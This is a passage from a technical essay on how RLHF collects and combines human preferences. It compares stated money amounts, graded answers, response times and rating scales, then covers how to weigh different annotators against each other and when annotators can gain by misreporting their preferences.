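Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, who gave more than 25,000 judgments of responses from existing chatbot datasets. One annotator put a value of 6.34 on replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures. In another label, a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. The annotators said stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing. Nobody had to pay the stated amounts, and people who expect their answers to influence the model may exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum point to economics experiments in which answers are often similar with and without real payment. Some of their labels express each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement instead of in money.

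Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose a response and stated an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. In this set-up, training on choices favours the model that wins on more prompts, and training on amounts favours the model whose wins are worth more in total. In 90.3% of the 401 cases, the amounts led to a model the annotator liked at least as well as the other, compared with 83.3% for choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% for amounts and 33.3% for choices.

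This is good evidence that the amounts people stated add up to something close to their overall judgment. It doesn't show that they would pay those amounts, because the same people supplied both answers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may have made the difference look larger than it is.

The evidence from full-scale training is weaker. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted annotators' amounts with about 56% less squared error than the model trained on choices. The amounts are therefore not just noise, though only the first model had learned to predict them. The table shows other results from the same experiment.

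| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the annotator's amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Neither model did much better than chance on the unweighted measure. Training on amounts mainly changed which pairs the model got right, making it less accurate on style, as intended. The Arena-Hard result is consistent with this, but both models lost nearly all their comparisons, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance test for the difference.

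Annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small shared set. This is only weak evidence of how stable one person's amounts are. Measuring that would require asking the same person again.

### Graded answers

A simpler question is whether a response is "slightly" or "much" better. Developers can use the answer as a margin. If the grades are k = 1, 2 and 3, the loss for a pair becomes

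log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − k)))

so that training pushes the scores further apart when the annotator reports a stronger preference. This assumes that grades 1 and 2 are as far apart as grades 2 and 3.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser use such margins and test whether the grades contain information. They left out one annotator at a time from the HelpSteer3 dataset and looked at pairs on which all the others chose the same response. When the others' grades were weak, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When their grades were stronger, the remaining annotator agreed in all 3,929 votes. This supports the order of the grades but not equal spacing between them. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that a strong grade might reflect a clearer prompt rather than a larger difference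 in quality. Their test also measures agreement between people, and only on pairs where the other annotators were unanimous.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether people make the same choice twice. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own chatbot history, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

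| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers considered the "slightly better" answers too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the others. With so few answers, the difference between the grades could easily be chance. A larger test could also show how far apart the grades are. Suppose that all pairs with the same grade have the same utility gap, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a β of 1, and nobody answers "about the same". Someone who picks their favourite with probability p then repeats their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under these assumptions, the rates in the table imply gaps of about 0.9 for "slightly better" and 1.7 for "much better", a ratio of nearly two. But if just three more "slightly better" answers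 had stayed the same, the gap for "slightly better" would have been 1.4.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid the question of spacing by using only the order of the grades. They sort comparisons by strength, usually within one annotator's answers, and train the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. If the predicted gaps, from the strongest preference to the weakest, are s₁, …, s_k, training maximises the product over j of

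e^(sⱼ) / (1 + e^(sⱼ) + … + e^(s_k))

Each factor is the probability of picking comparison j as the strongest of those that remain, including an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to e^s / (1 + e^s), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared chatbot responses and marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these grades raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over standard training, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.41). About a third of the comparisons could not be paired with a differently graded comparison from the same annotator, which limited the data the method could use.

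Sorting pairs by how far four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 points and matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. But this improvement isn't evidence of how strongly each annotator preferred a response, because four people can agree when their preferences are slight and split evenly when they are strong.

### Response time

People usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it is strong enough to decide. Let v be the utility of response y minus that of y′. The evidence starts at zero and changes over time τ as

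E(τ) = vτ + B(τ)

where B is random noise. The person chooses y if the evidence reaches a boundary b, and y′ if it reaches −b. A higher boundary means more caution. The probability of choosing y is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a β of 2b. The average decision time is b · tanh(bv)/v, or b² if v is zero. With b equal to 1 and time in arbitrary units, this gives the following values:

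| Utility difference v | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the difference increases from 2 to 4, choices barely change but response time halves. Response time is therefore most useful where choices contain the least information about preference strength.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, count a choice of y as 1 and a choice of y′ as −1. Their method uses the fact that the average choice divided by the average time equals v when b is 1. They proved that for linear reward models, the error of ordinary training grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly. But they assume that everybody has the same reward function. If people with different reward functions split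 their votes evenly, the average choice is zero, so the formula gives zero even if one response is better on average.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on response time, large for fast answers and close to zero for very slow ones. The paper shows that one smooth weighting function makes the expected result equal v, whatever v is. Averaging over people then gives the population's average utility difference, even if each person answers anonymously and only once.

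In an earlier example, the vote between Y and Z split evenly because a quarter of people strongly preferred Y and the rest slightly preferred Z. If those people follow the drift-diffusion model with the same β of 1, those who choose Y take about 24% less time on average than those who choose Z. If everyone were indifferent, people would take equally long to choose either option. Response times can therefore distinguish these two populations, even though their pooled choices are the same.

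The method can estimate the boundary b from the response times, but it requires everybody to have the same boundary. This shared boundary also puts their utilities on one scale. With a utility difference of 1, someone whose boundary is 2 takes about two and a half times as long as someone whose boundary is 1, so a careful annotator can look indifferent.

Researchers have tested response time on very different kinds of data:

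| Source | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Real image pairs, but simulated choices and times | Less error in the learned rewards than with choices alone |
| Echenique and colleagues | 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later | Similarity of 0.998 to the average preference, against 0.993–0.994 from choices alone |
| Xing | 31,854 perceptual judgments of which of two bars was closer to a target angle | Average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference |
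| Kaufmann and colleagues | Real annotation of chatbot responses | RewardBench 2 score of 47.2%, against 52.6% for standard training |

The money experiment is encouraging, but choices alone already came very close to the target, and the comparison covers only the direction of the average preference, not its size. In the perceptual experiment, a single response time contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, far less than the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally likely sizes. The effect of a given difference on choices also varied sixfold among the 25 participants. Differences in caution, eyesight or attention could explain some of this variation.

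In the only test on real annotation, response times were no better than random rankings, which scored 47.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within one annotator's answers and between texts of similar length. They suspect the recorded times were the problem, because these included time spent grading the preference, rating separate qualities and justifying answers. A dataset that timed only the choice might give a better result. In simulations, where the times reflected preference strength, their method needed only 61–83% as much data as standard training.

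Even a clean measurement of response time would include reading time. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in the options as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. Annotators may also answer quickly because they skipped some of the text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which describes tracking reading with a mouse-controlled display, suggests comprehension questions to encourage annotators to read both responses in full.

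Difficulty is a more serious problem. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is difficult to see. An annotator may spot a spelling mistake at once but need minutes to find a dangerous error in medical advice. Response time would then wrongly suggest that the spelling mistake matters more. Correcting statistically for text length or each annotator's usual speed would not fix this.

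Habit can also produce fast choices. Xing's model includes a default tendency that shifts choices regardless of the responses' value. Someone who always picks the response with bullet points may answer quickly without caring much about the result. Randomising which response appears on the left would reveal a habit of choosing that side, but not a habit of choosing a familiar format.

### Ratings and lotteries

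With numerical ratings, annotators score each response separately. Whitfill and Slocum object that a rating of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a rating of 1. Training uses only the differences between scores, so ratios don't matter, but the step from 1 to 2 may still differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. A one-point difference also needs to mean the same amount on every prompt. If an annotator gives 5 to a good poem and 1 to a bad one, and the same scores to safe and dangerous medical advice, the ratings don't show which difference matters more. The label "much better" has the same weakness unless annotators consider importance when they use it.

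Individuals can be fairly consistent when they use such scales, even if they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. Ratings picked evenly at random would be that close only 52% of the time. Different annotators agreed only modestly on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But these annotators rated similarity rather than quality, and a one-point shift can erase the difference between a 3 and a 4.

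For ratings of the responses themselves, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 among nine annotators who rated 300 responses. This correlation measures agreement between people, but they could hardly have agreed so closely if each had rated erratically. The result may not carry over to the questions that matter most for pluralistic alignment, where people's values differ and each person's views may be less settled.

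Annotators can show how strongly they prefer one response to another by choosing between lotteries over responses, without having to invent numbers. If an annotator's choices satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, they determine the relative sizes of that annotator's preferences. But if each lottery involves responses to only one prompt, every prompt has its own unit of preference strength, so the choices can't settle trade-offs between prompts.

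Measuring how strongly a person prefers one update to another requires gambles on the model's behaviour across prompts. Suppose one update would certainly correct the spelling in a story, and another would remove a dangerous error from a medical answer with probability p and otherwise change nothing. Someone who is indifferent between them when p is 1% values the medical correction 100 times as much as the spelling correction. If they answered 2% by mistake, the estimate would fall to 50, so small errors in the answer can greatly change the estimate when the stakes are very unequal. People who dislike gambling may also demand a higher probability before they give up the certain improvement, which makes the medical correction look less valuable than they think it is.

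*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) accounts for mistakes by treating each choice as depending on the lottery's expected utility plus a random error, and by restricting the shape of the utility function so that a few errors can't distort it too much. The utility must rise with the outcome, level off as outcomes improve, and never change too abruptly. These restrictions make sense for sums of money, which have a natural order and size, but chatbot responses have neither until somebody has measured how good they are. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying lottery choices in future work, and it is still unclear how reliably annotators would answer such questions about a chatbot.

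## Putting different people on one scale

A developer who has measured how strongly each user prefers one response to another must still decide how to convert one user's units into another's. A common target for RLHF when users differ, as stated in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), is a reward model that adds up their utilities. That sum is meaningless without a common unit, and the choice of unit can determine the result.

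### Three users, three winners

Suppose three users share a model, and each user states in dollars how much better every response is than their least favorite. The table shows their answers added up in different ways.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | $100 | $40 | $0 |
| User 2 | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| User 3 | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Total in dollars | $100 | $58 | $20 |
| Total after scaling each user's values to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
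| Total after dividing each user's values by their standard deviation | 2.43 | 4.98 | 4.45 |
| Majority votes won | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding dollars picks A, equalising people's ranges or standard deviations picks B, and majority voting picks C.

The three ways of totaling differ only in the exchange rate they use between users. Let w be the value of user 1's dollar relative to a dollar of user 2's or user 3's. A then totals 100w, B totals 40w + 18, and C totals 20. A has the highest total if w is above 0.3, B if it is between 0.05 and 0.3, and C if it is below 0.05. Adding dollars sets w to 1, equal ranges set it to 0.1, and equal standard deviations set it to about 0.11.

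Now suppose the developer drops A and rescales using only B and C. User 1's range shrinks from $100 to $40, but the other users' ranges shrink from $10 to $1, so w falls to 1/40. C now beats B by 2 to 1. C would also overtake B if A stayed but user 1 valued it at $20 and the others at $9.50. This is the violation of IIA for utilities seen earlier in relative utilitarianism, which scales by range. Adding dollars avoids it because the exchange rate between users is fixed.

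### Money

Using money as the unit assumes that what a person would pay for an improvement doesn't depend on how much money they have (no wealth effects). It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

The second assumption is hard to defend when incomes differ. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, and users 2 and 3 earn the same. Then A is best if user 1 earns less than 3.3 times as much as they do, B if user 1 earns between 3.3 and 20 times as much, and C if user 1 earns more than that. Caradonna and Raines note that the economist Paul Samuelson called adding up money measures of utility a "perversion".

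Whitfill and Slocum, who collected the willingness-to-pay labels, divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves preferences unchanged. That is true of a single preference, which is all they set out to model. But if annotators have different preferences, dividing each one's amounts by a different number changes how much those amounts count relative to other annotators'. In the example above, it replaces A with B.

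Whitfill and Slocum also report that the pooled amounts have a single peak and thin tails after this step, and they take this shape as a sign that combining annotators caused no problems. This is weak evidence, because the step gives every annotator the same spread however much they had at stake.

### Equal range or equal spread

Researchers often standardise ratings of AI outputs by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which gives z-scores. *QoNext* (2025) describes doing this to 15,768 ratings of chatbot answers to remove "individual scaling bias". In *CogManip* (2026), annotators scored dialogues for manipulation, and some used scores from 0 to 120. The researchers standardised each annotator's scores before comparing them with an AI judge's.

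*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explains the usual reason for putting raters on one scale. Harsh raters give scores of greater magnitude, so they dominate a simple average, which is undesirable if the researcher trusts all raters equally. But a harsh rater may be finding real errors that others miss, and one alternative in the paper gives more weight to ratings that identify more errors.

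Standardising assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. It removes differences in how people use numbers, but it also removes real differences in how much they care. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people how likely various events were and left their answers unstandardised for a related reason. It argued that someone who never answers above 95 out of 100 may be deliberately refusing to call anything certain.

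The result also depends on which responses each person happened to rate. If an annotator sees mostly good responses and a few terrible ones, their ratings will have a large standard deviation, so each point on their scale will count for less. Subtracting each annotator's average is harmless if everyone rates the same responses, but otherwise it can hide that one annotator's responses were better than another's.

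Dividing each user's rewards by their mean is a poor way to rescale them because the zero point of a reward function is arbitrary. In the three-user example, this method makes B the best response, but adding $1,000 to all of user 2's and user 3's values would make A the best, even though it changes none of their preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports that dividing each user type's rewards by their mean gave highly biased results in a simulated maze.

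When developers learn weights instead of scores, they have to choose a scale for the weights. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to choose between the overall results of policies for allocating donor hearts. The results covered six measures, such as life-years gained and survival on the waiting list. The researchers estimated each participant's weight on each measure from about 40 answers per person. They then scaled each person's weights so that their squares added up to 1, and averaged the scaled weights across participants.

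Zilberstein and colleagues note that the weights could add up to 1 instead of their squares. The choice matters when some people care about one measure and others about many. Suppose one person cares only about life-years and another cares equally about all six measures. The first person's weight on life-years is 1 on either scale. The second person's weights are 0.17 each if the weights add up to 1, but 0.41 each if their squares do. Consider a policy that improves life-years by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and worsens each of the other measures by 0.2. The first person gains 0.2. The second loses 0.13 if the weights add up to 1 and 0.33 if their squares do, so the policy raises the two people's total in the first case and lowers it in the second.

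### Equal choice noise

Standard reward training compares the strength of different people's preferences, even though annotators supply no numbers. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model with the same choice sharpness β for everyone treats people who choose equally consistently as caring equally. But Xing shows that choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap, so a careful annotator with a mild preference can produce the same labels as a careless one with a strong preference.

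In the experiment where 25 people judged the angles of bars, the sharpness of their choices varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70. Suppose a developer fits separate scores for each of the three users, assumes they all have the same β, and adds up the scores. If user 1's sharpness per dollar were a sixth of the others', w would be 1/6 and B would replace A. Judging angles is very different from judging chatbot responses, so annotators' sharpness could vary more or less than this.

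Even if β is the same for everyone, pooling labels loses information about strength of preference, as shown earlier. In the three-user example, the winner depends on the size of β. The table shows the share of comparisons each response would win, with β measured per dollar.

| β | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.7% | 49.9% | 45.4% | A |
| 0.1 | 51.9% | 55.9% | 42.2% | B |
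| 2 | 33.3% | 54.0% | 62.7% | C |

The more consistent people are, the less user 1's strong preference counts. Training annotators to make fewer mistakes could therefore change which response gets the highest reward, even if nobody's values changed.

Estimating a separate β for each annotator helps if all annotators have the same utilities, because any difference in consistency then reflects carefulness. If their utilities differ, doubling one person's β and halving all their utilities leaves the model's predictions of their choices unchanged, so the developer has to assume something about either carefulness or stakes.

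Unequal sharpness can also cause errors when people agree completely. Suppose everyone values response X at 2, Y at 1 and Z at 0, but different annotators judge each pair. Sharpness (β) is 0.1 for those who compare X with Y, 0.05 for those who compare X with Z, and 0.5 for those who compare Y with Z. X wins 52.5% of its comparisons with each of the others, and Y beats Z 62% of the time. The majority picks the better response in every pair, yet Y has the highest average win rate and so gets the highest reward. This example is adapted from Xing. Assigning annotators to pairs at random would prevent the error on average.

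Random assignment doesn't help if people's consistency is related to their opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the more consistent annotators were also stricter about harm. If that consistency carries over from ratings to choices, using choice noise as the unit would give their views more weight.

Annotators are also often inconsistent. In one of the paper's two datasets, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 on 56% of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated, compared with 37% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Standardising would not help either, because it would treat this random variation as strength of preference.

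### How people use rating scales

Survey researchers have studied for decades whether one person's 70 out of 100 means the same as another's. The clearest measurements come from Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked about 3,350 online workers in the United States to rate their well-being and answer 18 calibration questions. Each calibration question, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100, should have the same answer for everyone, so people who answer differently are probably using the scale differently.

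Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers describe most of these differences. A shift moves all of a person's answers up or down, and a stretch spreads them out or squeezes them together. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The average stretch was 1 by definition, and 95% of people's stretches lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretches remained, but only about half the variation in shifts.

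Shifts cancel out when the same person rates both responses, but stretches don't. Suppose the numbers in the three-user example were ratings out of 100 instead of dollars, and user 1 had a stretch of 1.6 while the others had 0.4. Dividing each user's ratings by their stretch gives totals of 62.5 for A, 70 for B and 50 for C, so B would win instead of A. These stretches are extreme, but well within the survey's range.

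People also differ in ways that shifting and stretching their scores doesn't capture. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few focal values of the scale when they answer life-satisfaction questions. Less educated people are more likely to do this, which makes the benefits of education look smaller than they are.

The steps of a scale may also be unequal for a single person. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure this as the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its maximum possible value. A five-point scale whose last step is twice as large as each of the others is 20% non-linear on this measure. In their experiments, most people used scales in a nearly linear way. They then re-analysed published research on well-being and found that plausible non-linearity could reverse the sign of about 25% of results, or about 60% if they allowed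 any increasing transformation. Ratios between effects, such as how much income would make up for unemployment, were much more fragile than signs. Training relies on such ratios whenever it weighs a large gain for some users against small losses for others.

Evidence about ratings of AI outputs is more limited. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) discuss two common patterns, severity and a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. They use a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, to separate the quality of an output from the rater's habits.

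Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments by people and by language models. Raters answered several questions about each comment. In the model, the log odds of choosing answer k over the next lower answer are

h − d − a − tₖ

where h is how hateful the comment is, d is how demanding the question is, a is how high a bar the rater sets, and tₖ belongs to the answer. Nine language models put comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.916. But the models set a much higher bar than people for the most serious categories, such as calls for violence. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to set a higher bar overall. A developer who replaces an AI judge with a newer one may therefore change the scale without meaning to.

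The Rasch model corrects for shifts but not stretches, because a one-point increase in h changes every rater's log odds by the same amount. This is the equal-noise assumption again. The model also assumes that each comment has one level of hatefulness for everyone, which is reasonable when raters are measuring a shared property but not when they are saying what they want from a chatbot.

### What calibration questions can correct

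Developers could easily add calibration questions to an annotation task, but correcting each annotator separately would not work well. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretch was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Dividing someone's ratings by such a rough estimate can produce extreme values when the estimate is close to zero. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct population-wide averages and other statistics.

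Their formulas also show when the correction matters. If d is the true gap between a person's opinions of two responses, that person reports a gap of s · d, apart from random error. Since the average stretch is 1,

average reported gap = average true gap + Cov(s, d)

where Cov is the covariance, which is zero if stretches are unrelated to opinions. In a large population, differences in scale use then cancel out. They bias the result only if people who stretch the scale also tend to favour one of the responses. That is possible, because Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varies with age, income and education, although demographic traits explained only 14% of the variation in stretches.

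Questions about grey circles can correct only for differences in scale use that are common to all kinds of question, which made up about three-fifths of the variation. The rest was specific to a topic. Anchoring vignettes, which ask people to rate the situation of an imaginary person, can be closer to the topic. But people may fill in missing details from their own lives, so they may not all be rating the same situation. A vignette for chatbot users might describe a fixed improvement, such as removing a factual error from a recipe, and ask how much better it makes the answer. People who cook would reasonably give it a higher rating, and a correction would wrongly treat this as a habit of using large numbers.

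Calibration also doesn't help when people understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Even if each answers consistently, shifting or rescaling their ratings won't make them measure the same thing.

### Checking whether the scale matters

This evidence doesn't answer the earlier objection that every common scale is a moral choice. Calibration can show that two people mean the same thing by "10 points better", but not that the improvement should count equally for both. Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling their corrected figures "true" well-being because doing so would require further philosophical assumptions.

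The objection is correct, but refusing to compare people doesn't avoid it. A majority vote that puts C above B counts user 2's $1 preference as much as user 1's $40 preference. A developer has to choose some exchange rate, explicitly or not. The better reply is that the rate often doesn't need to be exact, as in Sen's example of Nero.

To check this, a developer first chooses a lowest and a highest reasonable weight for each user. Response x beats y at every combination of weights in these ranges if

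Σ lowᵢ · gainᵢ > Σ highᵢ · lossᵢ

where the first sum covers the users who prefer x and the second covers those who prefer y. In the three-user example, suppose users 2 and 3 have a weight of 1 and user 1's weight w could be anything from 0.1 to 1. This range includes the dollar, range and standard-deviation scales. B beats C throughout, because user 1's gain counts for at least 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the others lose only 2. The developer can therefore rule out C without settling on a scale.

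The choice between A and B depends on the scale, and it changes at w = 0.3. The narrower question is now whether a dollar to user 1 is worth more or less than 30 cents to the others, and information about incomes might settle it. If the developer also considers it reasonable to rescale over B and C alone, the range has to extend down to w = 1/40, and the check no longer rules out C.

Kaiser and Lepinteur's approach suggests a second test: find the smallest distortion that would reverse a result and ask whether it is plausible. In the dollar total, A loses its lead if user 1's weight falls by a factor of 3.3. Incomes often differ by more than that, so A's lead is not robust. With equal ranges, B loses to A if user 1's weight triples and to C if it halves.

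Results for large groups can be more robust, because individual errors in scale tend to cancel out. Suppose people rate response X 5 points higher than Y on average, and the true gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. The stretches in the survey had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they had a correlation of 0.5 with the gap, which would be high, they would account for 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3 points of that lead. X would still be ahead without those 3 points, but a lead of only 2 points could be reversed.

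The remaining dangerous errors are those shared by a whole group, such as poorer users stating smaller amounts of money. A developer can test for these by doubling and halving each group's weight and seeing which responses change rank. On prompts where the ranking changes, the developer has to judge which group has more at stake or give different users different answers.

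## Honest reporting and strategic feedback

Putting people's answers on one scale is useful only if the answers are honest. Someone who knows how a developer will combine the answers may get a better result by misstating their own. Suppose the developer adds up ratings from 0 to 10, and the other annotators' ratings total 20 for response A and 23 for response B. The last annotator's honest ratings are 7 for A and 5 for B, so B wins 28 to 27. If this annotator instead rates A 10 and B 0, A wins 30 to 23.

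A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting their preferences. A majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, but adding up ratings is not, because it gives people a reason to exaggerate how strongly they prefer a response. With two responses, they can do this without knowing what others will say, since giving their favourite 10 and the other 0 can never hurt them. If everyone does this, the totals are just vote counts, and the developer loses the information about strength of preference that the ratings were supposed to provide.

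### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that a similar problem arises for voting rules that take a ranking from each person and select one winner. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always select the same person's favourite among those options.

A designer can avoid Arrow's theorem by collecting utilities that are comparable across people, but Gibbard's theorem still applies because it covers any kind of ballot, including scores, stated amounts of money or thousands of pairwise labels. If a method has at least three possible results, uses no randomness and has no dictator, then somebody, with some set of preferences, has no ballot that is best whatever the others submit. That person sometimes has to guess what the others will do, so following an instruction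 to "answer honestly" can't always be in their interest.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that turn rankings into a random choice. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ranking or chooses between two fixed options. If the rule must also select any option that everybody ranks first, the only possibility is random dictatorship, which draws a person with probabilities fixed in advance and selects that person's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing every strategyproof rule is still an open problem when people report utilities instead of rankings.

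Standard RLHF collects only choices, but people can manipulate it too, because it ranks responses roughly by Borda count. In an earlier example, three annotators rank the responses ABC and two rank them BAC, which gives A a Borda count of 8, B 7 and C 0. If the two annotators falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's count falls to 6 and their favourite, B, wins with 7. Because the Borda count violates IIA, opinions of C affect whether A or B wins, which gives people a reason to misstate them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that always select a Condorcet winner. By Gibbard's theorem, these rules can only reduce manipulation, not eliminate it.

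Restricting people's preferences can remove the incentive to misreport. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, while a rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, closer to what the evaluator wants. The median is 6 in both cases. The median is strategyproof as long as each person only wants the group's rating to be as close as possible to their own, which is a single-peaked preference.

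People usually care more about which response they get than about its score, and in that case they can sometimes gain by misreporting their ratings even when the median is used. Suppose the response with the highest median rating wins. One annotator honestly rates A 7 and B 6, a second rates A 5 and B 8, and a third rates both 9. The medians are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. If the first annotator instead rates A 10, A's median rises to 9 and A wins.

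Conitzer and colleagues add that people have less reason to misreport if they know little about other people's preferences or about the rule. They don't recommend relying on such ignorance, for the same reason that relying on obscurity is poor computer security.

### What one annotator can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied these ideas to training. They assume linear social choice, in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer knows who gave each label. In their model, annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise, and a dishonest annotator labels as if they had different weights. They examined two existing methods for handling disagreement among annotators and found that both can be manipulated.

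The first method estimates everyone's weights and maximises total utility, with some caution about estimation errors. Suppose response A has 0.5 points each of detail and humour, while response B has 0.75 points of detail and no humour. Annotator 1 values only detail and annotator 2 values only humour, each with a weight of 1.

| Annotator 1's labels | Total for A | Total for B | Winner | Annotator 1's true utility |
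|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 |
| As if humour had a weight of −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

Annotator 1 gets the more detailed response by pretending to dislike humour. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would not prevent this, since B would still win by 0.53 to 0.5. The second method maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator, and the same pretence works there because annotator 1 appears to get nothing from A.

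In the worst case, a single annotator can destroy almost all the benefit of the first method. In an example adapted from the researchers' proof, ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each, and an eleventh cares only about humour. Response A has 0.99 points of accuracy. Response B has no accuracy, but it has 0.01 points of humour and one point of formality, which nobody cares about. With honest labels, A's total is 9.9 and B's is at most 0.01. If the eleventh annotator labels as if formality had a weight of 10, B's total appears to be 10 and B wins. Damage this extreme is possible only because the method allows one person's weight to be as large as the other ten people's combined. If weights were capped at 1, the eleventh annotator could not change this result.

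Making a method strategyproof can also greatly reduce the total utility it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest achievable total utility. Their proof gives each response its own feature, which turns training into an ordinary election to which Gibbard's theorems apply. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a favorite response that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one compromise at 0.99, for a total of 99. A dictator, whether fixed or drawn at random, picks their own favorite, which has a total of about 1. A rule that chooses between two fixed options does no better if the compromise isn't one of them.

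### A median for each feature

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the form of the model's options. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), estimates each annotator's weights from that person's own labels, then takes the median weight on each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers every set of weights that fits the labels reasonably well and selects the model that does best under the least favourable medians.

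The crucial assumption is that a model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best model for a given set of medians then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Each annotator in effect votes for more or less of each feature, and the majority decides. Because each vote is separate and has only two options, annotators gain nothing by exaggerating.

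The three annotators from the earlier Condorcet cycle have weights of 2, −1 and −1 on humour and 1, 1 and −2 on detail. The medians are −1 and 1, so the model becomes serious and detailed. Annotator 1 could claim a weight of 20 on humour and the median would still be −1.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With limited data, an estimate can fall on the wrong side of zero by chance, which leaves some incentive to misreport. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the most an annotator can gain is on the order of

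κ · √(d/n)

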